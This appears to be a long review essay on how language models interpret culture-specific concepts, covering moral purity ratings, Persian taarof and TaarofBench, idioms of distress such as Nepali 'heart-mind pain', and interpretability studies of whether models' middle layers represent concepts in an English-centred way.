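In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. To find out which moral foundation was responsible, the researchers removed one at a time. Removing care, which the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese participants did, narrowed the gap, but removing purity did not.

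Changing the language of the prompt made little difference. When the language matched the participants' nationality, the similarity between models and people rose by 0.017, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between the two nationalities was about ten times as large (0.175).

National averages were also a poor guide to individuals. On this questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly could still misjudge most of its Chinese users.

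In March, UMass Amherst (2026) announced a paper on moral stereotyping in language models by Aliah Zewail and colleagues, who found that low purity ratings are part of what makes models look Western. The models Aksoy tested, however, rated purity higher in Western languages. Haslett and colleagues note this conflict, but Aksoy compared each model with itself in another language, while Zewail's group compared models with people. A model could rate purity at 3.4 in English and 3.1 in Arabic and still rate it far lower than most Arabic speakers do.

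A prompt can also name a country. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models answer as people from 19 countries, 50 times for each. The countries include Belgium and Saudi Arabia but not India, where Shweder's group did the interviews that led psychologists to study purity.

Münker concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures, but the published statistics for purity are more mixed. Six models rated six purity statements, and 26 of the 36 tests for variation by country were significant. Six of the ten non-significant results came from Mistral 7B, whose ratings didn't vary significantly on any of the statements. The other five models' ratings all varied on chastity, virginity and the sacredness of the body, but varied less consistently on swearing, natural medicine and unusual sexual tastes.

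These tests show that the answers changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Münker reports how far each model was from the human answers, but combines all six foundations and seems to mislabel the result. The paper calls it a mean absolute difference and gives 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. Two ratings between 1 and 5 can't differ by more than 4, so the figure is probably a sum over the foundations. If so, the average error was about 0.8 points per foundation, and the error for purity could be larger or smaller.

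### What can one purity score mean?

Averaging six ratings makes sense if they tend to rise and fall together, as they might when one underlying attitude affects all of them. Even then, two people with the same average can hold very different views. The table gives invented ratings for a devout doctor and a health-food enthusiast.

| Purity statement, in brief | Doctor | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
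| The body is like a temple | 5 | 5 |
| Chastity is a virtue | 5 | 2 |
| Casual swearing is upsetting | 3 | 4 |
| An acquaintance's harmless fetish would cause unease | 3 | 4 |
| Natural medicines are preferable | 1 | 5 |
| Virginity until marriage is admirable | 5 | 2 |
| **Purity score** | **3.67** | **3.67** |

Both score 3.67, but an assistant that recommended a herbal remedy because of that score would please the enthusiast and annoy the doctor. If it inferred from a user's liking for herbal remedies that the user also respected chastity, it would be wrong about the enthusiast. This is the reverse of the missing-column problem in the child's story ratings. The observer's concept is too broad, so the observer assumes the person has one attitude toward things they value quite differently.

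The score can still describe a population. If people in one country score a point higher than people in another, they probably differ in some of these attitudes, and the six separate averages would show which. Researchers who test models could publish those averages too, which would show, for instance, whether a model's purity score falls in Arabic because its answers become less strict about sex or less favorable to natural medicine.

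A separate test is needed to show whether a model knows that a nap ends ritual purity or that sewage doesn't defile a goddess, because no breakdown of these six statements would show this.

### The magistrate and the cow dung

In *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) used stories instead of ratings. They gave five models, all now old, twelve stories about local Indian customs. In one, the user is a magistrate in Uttar Pradesh whose duties include health and sanitation. Just before a *puja*, an act of worship, he sees the temple priest spreading cow dung on the walls of the room. The priest also sends volunteers to fetch cow urine for another ritual. After the magistrate stops the proceedings, someone files a complaint against him, and he asks the model to help him judge whether he was wrong.

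The researchers marked the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash correct. They marked those from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral wrong for putting people's well-being ahead of a centuries-old practice. They never state the gold label, but it must be that the magistrate should not have intervened.

The story contains a good test of the concept. Many Hindus revere the cow and regard its dung and urine as pure, so the priest is purifying the room, though the magistrate thinks he is contaminating it. A model that describes the dung only as filth confuses ritual purity with hygiene.

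But the magistrate doesn't ask what the dung is for. Whether he was wrong also depends on how dangerous it was, what powers he had, and how much risk justifies interrupting worship. Dung can carry harmful bacteria, but it's unclear from the story whether anyone would touch it before eating or drink the urine, or whether he spoke to the priest first. India's constitution protects religious practice "subject to public order, morality and health", so the law covers both sides of the conflict, but the gold label reflects only one.

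As a result, the label may not reflect how well a model understands purity. A model would fail if it explained exactly why the cow dung purifies the room, then said that the magistrate was right to act because volunteers might drink the urine. A model that defers to anything described as a ritual would pass, even if it didn't know why cow dung is considered purifying.

The researchers also added a hint to each story. Most hints point to a custom, such as bride price or a village's marriage rules, but the hint for the magistrate story is an instruction to "accommodate the social importance of religion", which is close to giving the model the side to take. With hints, Llama's correct answers across the twelve stories rose from 58% to 92%, but some of that increase may come from following instructions more than from understanding the stories.

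Another story about purity in the set has a more defensible label. A student sees Brahmins eating meat at a festival in West Bengal and is upset that they have brought a polluting substance into a sacred space. The student asks whether to report this as acceptable or as a breach of Brahmin vegetarianism. Brahmins in West Bengal commonly eat meat, so the answer depends mainly on a fact about the community. All five models answered correctly.

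The magistrate's story would work better as two questions. The first would be what the priest believes he is doing to the room, with the gold label that he is purifying it. The second would be what the magistrate should do, and it would have no single gold label. Graders could instead check whether the answer considers both the purification and the health risk, for example by suggesting that the magistrate let the *puja* go ahead but ask the volunteers to wash their hands before eating.

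## What happens when a polite refusal or a bodily complaint is taken at its word?

A reader can know what "hot", "mother" and "pure" mean to a speaker and still take a whole sentence too literally. At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who thanks him and gets out has misunderstood, because the driver expects his fare and the passenger should insist on paying. The offer is *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer, refuse and insist in ways that often differ from what they want. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) uses the taxi ride to introduce TaarofBench, which it describes as the first benchmark of how well language models understand taarof.

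### How much can an observer learn from a refusal?

Guests usually refuse food twice and accept the third offer, according to *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026). The first refusal is therefore poor evidence of what a guest wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all guests are hungry. An observer who takes refusals literally might assume that 10% of hungry guests and 90% of full ones turn down the first offer, and so put the chance that a guest who refuses is hungry at 10%. But if etiquette leads 90% of hungry guests and 98% of full ones to refuse, the correct figure is 48%, almost the same as the 50% chance before the refusal.

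An acceptance can be just as uninformative as a refusal. In one TaarofBench scenario, a guest has declined chocolate several times because he is full, but the host keeps insisting. The benchmark's correct answer is that he should accept a piece out of respect, even if he doesn't intend to eat it. A non-Iranian participant who read the scenario answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" A household assistant that recorded only first refusals and final acceptances might mistake a hungry guest's polite refusal for dislike of the food, and this guest's acceptance for a liking for chocolate.

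Reversing every answer wouldn't work either. If a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, the CEO should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. Some refusals are also sincere. A system that learned to treat "no" as only a polite first answer could seriously harm a user who declines a payment or a medical procedure.

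### What TaarofBench found

TaarofBench has 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, payments and compliments. Each scenario gives the model a place, a role and a remark, and the model replies in its own words. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets an expectation that the researchers took from academic and cultural sources. Etiquette calls for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios and for directness in the rest.

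The scenarios are less varied than their number suggests because GPT-4 wrote two variations of each original. The paper's count of 100 originals would give only 300 scenarios, so one of its figures must be wrong.

Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. One group was heritage speakers, who grew up with Persian as a family language in another country.

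| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models performed much like the non-Iranians. The models' high scores in the last column are weak evidence that they can identify when directness is appropriate, since a model with no knowledge of taarof that was always direct would also score well there. Native speakers departed from the gold labels in almost a fifth of the taarof scenarios, so a perfect score would mean following the etiquette sources more closely than native speakers do.

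The 34–42% also doesn't measure how often models interpret an offer correctly. In 44% of cases, the model has to begin the ritual itself, so there is no offer to misread. A model may also correctly infer that the driver wants his money and still produce a friendly "thank you". Some non-Iranian participants avoided the Persian response because it felt rude or insincere to them.

All five models did best with gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first, so the models had probably seen more text about this custom. Requests and compliments were the hardest topics.

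### Persian prompts and polite mistakes

When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, every model improved where taarof was expected. The gains ranged from 11 percentage points for Dorna to 33 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The models evidently contained some knowledge of taarof that their English answers didn't reflect. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the three larger models' results, which suggests that they had made little use of the country in the first place. The weaker performance in English is a problem for tourists in Tehran, who need the advice more than Iranians do and will probably ask for it in English.

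A general measure of politeness would miss most of these errors. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's answers through Polite Guard, a classifier from Intel, which rated 84.5% of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met the standards of taarof. Typical failures included accepting an offer immediately and making a direct request, both in courteous language. A developer who rewarded a model for general politeness would reward many of these answers, as the outside raters did in the earlier calculation about pooled ratings.

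Models also gave some appropriate answers for bad reasons. In 110 matched pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. In one restaurant scenario, it insisted on paying a woman's bill because men customarily pay, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man. The rule there is to insist regardless of the other person's gender, so a model that reasons this way might offend a male friend by letting him pay.

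### Can a model learn taarof?

Sadr and colleagues tried three ways to improve Llama 3 8B. The simplest was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on appropriate answers and, separately, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tested all three on 105 scenarios kept out of the training data.

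| Llama 3 8B | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| After fine-tuning on appropriate answers | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The paper's abstract reports gains from training of 21.8% and 42.3%, but these are percentage points on the taarof scenarios. The last column suggests that the models didn't just learn to refuse everything, which would have made them worse at being direct. However, the percentages imply that only 27 test scenarios called for directness, so DPO's improvement there amounts to two more correct answers.

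DPO brought the model's score close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but that score may overstate how well the model understood taarof. The researchers built all the scenarios from 30 types of taarof they had identified, so the model had probably been trained on most of the rules the test covered. GPT-4 also helped write the scenarios and the training answers, and then judged the results.

At least one of GPT-4's judgments looks wrong. A grandfather invites his grandchild to sit in the front of the car, and the expected response is to leave the better seat to the elder. In the model's answer before training, the grandchild asks to sit in the back because they like looking out of the window. This leaves the front seat to the grandfather, but GPT-4 marked it as a failure. In the answer after training, the grandchild asks for the same seat because they don't want to take the grandfather's, and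 GPT-4 marked it as a pass.

The more basic limitation is that each scenario ends after one reply. Taarof often takes several rounds, and a hungry guest eventually has to say yes. A model that always refused would pass many of these scenarios, even though it would never accept the food in a longer exchange.

### Later tests of politeness

All five models date from 2024, and no published study seems to have run TaarofBench on recent large models, which may do much better. Sakhaeirad and colleagues ran a broader Persian test, DivanBench, on seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. DivanBench covers 81 customs and superstitions, including taarof and the rule of refusing twice, but has no separate score for taarof.

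The models averaged 77% on factual questions about Persian culture and 55% on questions that applied customs to a situation. Sakhaeirad and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing a custom and using it. But the factual questions also cover history and geography, so the scores may differ because one set of questions is harder.

DivanBench also describes each custom twice, with one character who follows it and another who breaks it, and asks whether the person acted according to tradition. Six of the seven models answered yes too often. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 63% of the cases where the custom was followed and 73% of the violations, while Dorna2, its Persian-trained version, recognised 91% and 30%. The average of the two scores fell from 68% to about 60%, so the extra Persian text mainly made the model more likely to answer yes, and slightly worse at telling the cases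 apart. Dorna also did no better than Llama 3 on TaarofBench, scoring 40.7% against 41.7%.

A model may internally distinguish an indirect refusal from other remarks but still not respond to it well. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple measurement of small models' internal activity identified indirect refusals in Japanese with a score of 0.853 out of 1. The researchers plan to test whether strengthening that signal changes the models' answers.

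*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering one narrow kind of interaction, when developers want to know how well a model is aligned with a culture as a whole. That criticism is fair if someone uses the score to judge a model's overall alignment with Persian culture. But the narrowness helps in studying literal reading, because researchers can trace a wrong answer to a particular rule.

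### Heart-mind pain

Like a first refusal, a complaint about the body may mislead a reader who takes it literally. Nepali speakers who are sad or in despair may describe *man dukhne*, or "heart-mind pain". The *man* is the seat of emotion and memory. Nepali has another word, *mutu*, for the organ that pumps blood, so *man dukhne* is confused with heart disease mostly in translation.

Anthropologists call such expressions *idioms of distress*, a community's own ways of experiencing and communicating suffering. Some sound even more physical in English. *Trauma and mental health of medics in eastern Myanmar's conflict zones* lists a Karen expression for anxiety that translates as "liver is hot, heart is red". An assistant that took this literally might recommend a liver test.

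The opposite error is to replace the idiom with a psychiatric diagnosis. Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of depression in low resource settings*, asked 125 patients at rural clinics in Nepal whether they had experienced heart-mind problems in the past two weeks. Counsellors then interviewed the patients to diagnose depression, without knowing their results on a separate depression questionnaire.

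| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported heart-mind problems | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Reported none | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 17 | 108 | 125 |

Almost all the depressed patients reported heart-mind problems, but so did most of the others. Answering yes to a question about these problems raised a patient's estimated chance of depression only from 14% to 17%, while answering no lowered it to 3%. The question is therefore useful for deciding who doesn't need further screening. Kohrt and colleagues proposed following it with a question about whether the problem interferes with daily life, and giving the full questionnaire only to patients who answer yes to both. This would have halved the number of questionnaires and still identified 15 of the 17 depressed patients.

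Kohrt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which idioms of distress identified 61% of people with depression, so a system can't rule out depression just because someone doesn't use the local idiom.

Word choice also affects whether people seek help. Nepalis distinguish the heart-mind from the *dimaag*, or brain-mind, which controls reasoning and behaviour. Kohrt and Hruschka (2010), in *Nepali concepts of psychological trauma*, found that heart-mind distress was a socially acceptable reason for treatment, while idioms about the brain-mind added to stigma. Connecticut Public (2015) reported that people in rural Nepal stayed away from treatment when counsellors translated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with a phrase it renders as "brain shock". Kohrt explained that they regarded brain damage as permanent but thought a distressed heart could recover.

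An assistant that described a user's heart-mind pain as a "mental illness" could make her less willing to get help, even if she was depressed. Some people also reject the diagnosis itself. Clinicians have treated the Cambodian idiom *baksbat*, "broken courage", as a possible sign of PTSD, but trauma survivors interviewed for *Global Mental Health and Idioms of Distress* resisted this translation.

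A system that learns about idioms of distress may then mistake ordinary symptoms for them. Many depressed patients in Nepal complain of *jhum-jhum*, a numbness or tingling. *Culture and mental health in Nepal* describes research that found bodily complaints of this kind were about as common as in Western settings after accounting for physical illness. Someone with tingling hands may be distressed, but she may also have a disease that a doctor should look for.

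### Do models know how depression varies?

Clinical studies have often found that depressed patients in East Asia report more bodily symptoms than Western patients, who emphasise emotions. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients first reported bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. A common explanation is that physical complaints carry less stigma.

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They asked each model to answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India and choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Five were bodily, such as tiredness and poor sleep, and nine were psychological. Some prompts told the model to consider the person's culture, while others only named the nationality. The researchers ran each version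 100 times on GPT-4o and four small open-weight models.

With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and prompt showed the clinical pattern. Most differences between East and West were tiny. The models mostly chose the same symptoms for every nationality, especially tiredness and depressed mood. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because of safety training.

Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi moved 15 of the 30 combinations closer to the clinical pattern, as would be expected by chance, and the overall change wasn't statistically significant. The version of DeepSeek tested improved significantly, while GPT-4o moved further from the pattern. With taarof, by contrast, Persian prompts helped every model. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) did find that language shifted models' answers to questionnaires about mental health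 stigma.

A model can fail this test without misunderstanding a patient. The list came from an American diagnostic manual and left out idioms, headaches and tingling. Sakai and colleagues also acknowledge that the East–West difference may depend on whether clinicians use interviews or questionnaires. A model that reproduced the pattern perfectly might only have learned a stereotype, since even in the Malaysian study two in five patients didn't present with bodily symptoms.

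### A test on patients' own phrases

In *Lost without translation* (2025), Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to testing the idioms. They collected 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India, mostly from self-identified mental health professionals who reported how patients describe their mood. Each phrase described depression, normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania (in which a person is agitated and irritable). The researchers turned the phrases into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used a program to sort them into four groups.

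With the original scripts and IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, the groups matched the correct states for 31% of phrases. Calling every phrase "depression" would have scored 30%. A Google embedding model reached 81% with English translations by bilingual psychiatrists and 80% with translations by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result, 84%, came from translating the psychiatrists' English into Chinese and using a Chinese embedding model.

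Translators had already done much of the interpretation in the successful versions. One Bengali phrase literally means that the speaker's temper is hot, but the English version is "I'm in a foul mood right now", which leaves no idiom to misread. The more encouraging result is therefore that Gemini did nearly as well as the psychiatrists, which suggests that a chat model can interpret many of these phrases if asked to preserve their emotional content. However, many of the phrases were plain statements such as "I'm alright", and the test didn't examine what a chat model would advise.

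*The humanitarian AI paradox* (2026) warns that misread idioms could lead AI systems to refer people to the wrong service or to none. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but there is evidence that models tend to overrate distress in ordinary posts. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, collected ratings of 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans and mothers. Where a community's members saw no or only mild distress, open-weight models matched their ratings 31–44% of the time and mostly rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too high in these cases, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

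People who didn't know which community a post came from overestimated distress about as often as they underestimated it (18% and 19%), so the models' exaggeration wasn't simply an outsider's mistake. Telling the models about the community reduced the exaggeration but sometimes made them underestimate distress instead. The posts were in English, and all the raters lived in the United States. The researchers had also selected most of the posts for signs of distress, which may have made the exaggeration worse. If models also exaggerate distress in Nepali, a model that correctly understood heart-mind pain as emotional would still be likely to mistake everyday sadness for an illness.

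## How do language models represent concepts that English lacks?

Pardasani and Singh found that models often send birthday wishes to the wrong kind of uncle. The model may lose the distinction between a father's elder and younger brother while processing the prompt, or it may keep the distinction but fail to produce the right word. Researchers can't tell which happened from the message alone, so they have to examine what the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

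### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each of the model's layers (32 in Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta) adjusts this list in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a large table with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each vocabulary token a score, which the model converts into the probability that the token comes next.

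The *logit lens* applies this last step early. If h is the activation after a middle layer and W is the table, the researcher calculates softmax(W × h) and finds the most probable token. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The model continued with *eau*, but the lens showed the English word "water" in earlier layers.

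A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into parts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activation from a few entries in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Most strengths are zero. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give the feature a label, such as "plural noun". The method can't detect anything that the sum leaves out.

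In an *activation patching* experiment, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and pastes it into the same layer while the model processes a second prompt. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. The first prompt asked for "book" in Italian and the second for "lemon" in Chinese.

| Layer at which they pasted the activation | Most likely answer |
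|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The pasted activation therefore carried the output language from layer 12 onward, but the concept only from about layer 17 onward. A related method, *steering*, adds a chosen direction to an activation instead of replacing it.

### The case for an English-centred space

Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in those layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "and".

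Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards 72 words, such as "animal", using directions they had calculated from sentences in different languages. Directions from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They conclude that the models choose these words in an English-centred space. But the English directions may just be more accurate, because the models have seen much more English.

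The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with two other methods on the same activations. One, the tuned lens, learns to convert each layer's activations into the form the last layer uses. The other ignores vocabulary and identifies which language's typical activations each activation most resembles. Both methods detected less English than the logit lens. Nobody knows how large a role English actually plays, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

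The language that appears in a model's internal layers also depends on its training. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but none in mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens in a Japanese-trained model, starting from the early layers.

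Patching provides evidence of an English default without relying on any lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took activations from prompts that asked Gemma 3 4B for an English translation and pasted them into prompts that asked for another language. At layers 15 and 16 of 34, this switched most answers to English, even when the activation came from an unrelated sentence. The sentence's content began to transfer only at layer 17. Switches to more distant languages such as Hindi mostly began at layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order. Since the English default appears before the content does, it is stronger evidence of which language the model is preparing to write than of whether its concepts are English.

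### The case for shared concepts

Dumas and colleagues tested whether a concept's representation is tied to a language. They averaged a model's activations for the same concept from prompts in five languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model became more likely to produce the right Chinese word, and so did several other models they tested. This suggests that the languages share a representation of a concept such as "book", because averaging a separate version from each language should have produced a muddle.

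Qian and Scherrer found similar evidence in a reading-comprehension test. They chose questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but not in another, then copied activations from the successful version into the failing one. Accuracy was 22% when they swapped activations at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With activations from a different question, it was about 26%, roughly chance for four options.

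Language models also seem to share some representations of grammar across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and examined 23 languages. For each grammatical concept, they compared the 32 most influential features in each language and found that up to half were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. English marks gender almost only on pronouns, so this is modest evidence that a model trained mainly on English can represent a distinction that English hardly makes.

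Brinkmann and colleagues still expect the shared concepts to lean towards English. Neither study tested a concept that is hard to translate into English. Dumas and colleagues used simple words such as "book" and acknowledge that they didn't study language-specific ones such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### The case for language-specific features throughout

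Several researchers have proposed that language matters most in a model's first and last layers and much less in between. In October 2026, Martins and Dunn concluded in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that language-specific features are represented throughout the model. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. If the middle layers were language-neutral, the three versions of a sentence should have been about equally close to each language's average activation. But in the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of the versions were closest to their own language's average.

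They also trained a classifier to identify some 200 languages from the activations. Its average F1 score was 0.91 out of 1 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Hindi scored only 0.74 to 0.77, because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script.

This evidence comes from one very small model, and it concerns which language a sentence is in, not what the sentence means. Martins and Dunn averaged the activations of every token in a sentence, and those activations probably still contain traces of the words. Martins and Dunn accept that the same layers may also hold shared concepts. An activation can encode both the language and shared concepts, so their result is compatible with the one from Dumas and colleagues.

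### What would happen to *tau*?

English uses "uncle" for both the Hindi *tau* (father's elder brother) and *chacha* (father's younger brother), but Tamil has separate words, *periyappa* and *chithappa*. Translating from Hindi into Tamil would therefore test whether a model's middle layers preserve the distinction. A researcher could give the model a sentence containing *chacha*, replace its middle-layer activations with those for *tau*, and see whether the Tamil word changes from *chithappa* to *periyappa*.

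The table gives predictions derived from the three accounts. No published study seems to have tested them.

| Account | Middle layers for *tau* | Predicted effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| English-centred | "Uncle", the same as for *chacha* | The Tamil word stays *chithappa* |
| Shared concepts that lean towards English | A father's elder brother, pulled towards "uncle" | The word usually changes to *periyappa*, with some errors |
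| Language-specific throughout | A concept that still carries a Hindi signal | The word changes less reliably than in a Hindi-to-Hindi swap |

The first prediction follows only from a strong version of the English-centred account, because English speakers can say "father's elder brother", so an English-centred space could represent the distinction as a combination of ideas. The third prediction is the least certain, because a signal that a sentence is in Hindi does not indicate which brother is older.

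A variant of the averaging experiment could also test whether concepts are shared. If they are, averaging *tau* with its Tamil and Korean equivalents should make the right translation more likely, and adding the English "uncle" to the average should make it less likely.

English has no single word for *tau*, so the logit lens might show "uncle" under all three accounts and couldn't show which is correct. A classifier that separated *tau* from *chacha* couldn't either, because it might only detect that they are different words. A better test would be to train the classifier on the two Hindi words and try it on their Tamil equivalents.

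In the closest existing experiment, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied emotion words in small models trained only on Korean and English (*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*). They measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words with no single-word translation tended to be further from that neighbour than words that had one. A classifier based on these distances found 18 of the 19 Korean words with no single-word translation and 26 of the 27 English ones, though it also flagged some translatable words.

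These models evidently don't treat an untranslatable word as identical to its nearest English neighbour. But Jung and colleagues mainly measured the first and last layers, while the English-centred account concerns the middle layers. Tests of kinship, such as those by Pardasani and Singh and by Pashby, examine what models write. None of the studies described here examined how a model internally represents *hot-natured* foods or ritual purity.

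A model could also keep the distinction internally but lose it in its notes. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that AI agents often translate a task into English and plan in it. When told to reason in the task's language, models did so in fewer than 1% of responses. If an agent's plan refers to a *tau* as "uncle", the agent may rely on that plan in later steps and pick the wrong brother.

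### Moral foundations inside a model

Researchers have looked inside models for purity in the psychologists' sense. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, including purity, which they call sanctity. To find the purity direction in a given layer, they averaged the activations for the purity scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set:

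v = average(purity scenarios) − average(contrasting scenarios)

They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. Posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than other posts. In the seven models without chat training, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and was largest for purity in Qwen2.5 7B. Chat training changed the strength of these directions but didn't create them.

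The researchers report an AUC above 0.55 in every case, which is a weak signal at the low end. AUC is the chance that a random labelled post scores higher than a random unlabelled one, so random scoring would give 0.5. Each figure also comes from the layer that separated the posts best.

Steering gave stronger results. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The response was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering with ten sparse features per foundation worked at least as well in most tested cases.

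Yu, Yi and colleagues argue that separate directions support Haidt's theory of several foundations over the view that all morality concerns harm. But they had sorted the scenarios into foundations beforehand. Subtracting averages would also produce a direction separating recipes from football reports, so finding a direction for a category doesn't show that the mind has a foundation for it. A fairer test of the harm theory would compare purity scenarios with others that readers consider equally harmful.

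### What does a readable direction prove?

A model may not use a distinction that researchers can read from its activations. Qian and Scherrer found that a few dozen sparse features captured over 90% of the direction that separates Swedish from Norwegian Nynorsk in Gemma. Yet changing those features at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on which language the model wrote.

The researchers also found that pasting in whole activations switched 76–97% of answers to English, while changing the sparse features they had linked to English switched only 0–5%. Failing to find a concept among sparse features is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. The researchers caution that they changed only one position in the prompt, so the model may represent the Swedish–Norwegian distinction elsewhere.

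Steering shows that a direction can influence a model's answers, but the questions still have to test the right concept. Yu, Yi and colleagues measured purity with a questionnaire that doesn't cover ritual purity.

Srinivas's robe example suggests a better test. A researcher could write stories about a dirty robe that is ritually pure and a spotless one that is impure, then measure where they fall along the purity direction. If the story about the dirty robe falls among the violations, the direction probably tracks dirt or disgust. If ritual status determines the order of the stories, the researcher could steer along the direction and check whether the model's advice about washing before worship changes appropriately. Passing both tests would be good evidence that the model has the concept and uses it.

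Researchers' labels for a model's features can introduce a literal reading. If a feature responded to *pavitra*, the Hindi word for sacred purity, but was labelled "cleanliness", the label would be wrong even if the model had the right concept. Yu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe what each sparse feature responds to, then had people check the descriptions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which turns activations into text and then tries to rebuild the activations from that text.

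### Metaphors when the prompt names no country

The companies behind most leading models don't publish their weights, so outside researchers usually have to infer a model's concepts from its output. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ...". For each of five ideas (time, death, success, family and freedom), they asked for metaphors from the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no country. They collected 20 answers for each combination, or 600 metaphors in total, all in English.

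The researchers used a separate model to convert each metaphor into an embedding. They then checked whether the average embedding for prompts that named no country was closer to the American average or to another country's. It was significantly closer to the American average in 6 of 20 comparisons, significantly closer to the other country's in 2, and not significantly closer to either in 12. Five of the 6 comparisons closer to the American average concerned time or death. For family, the idea most relevant to kin terms, no comparison was significantly closer to either average.

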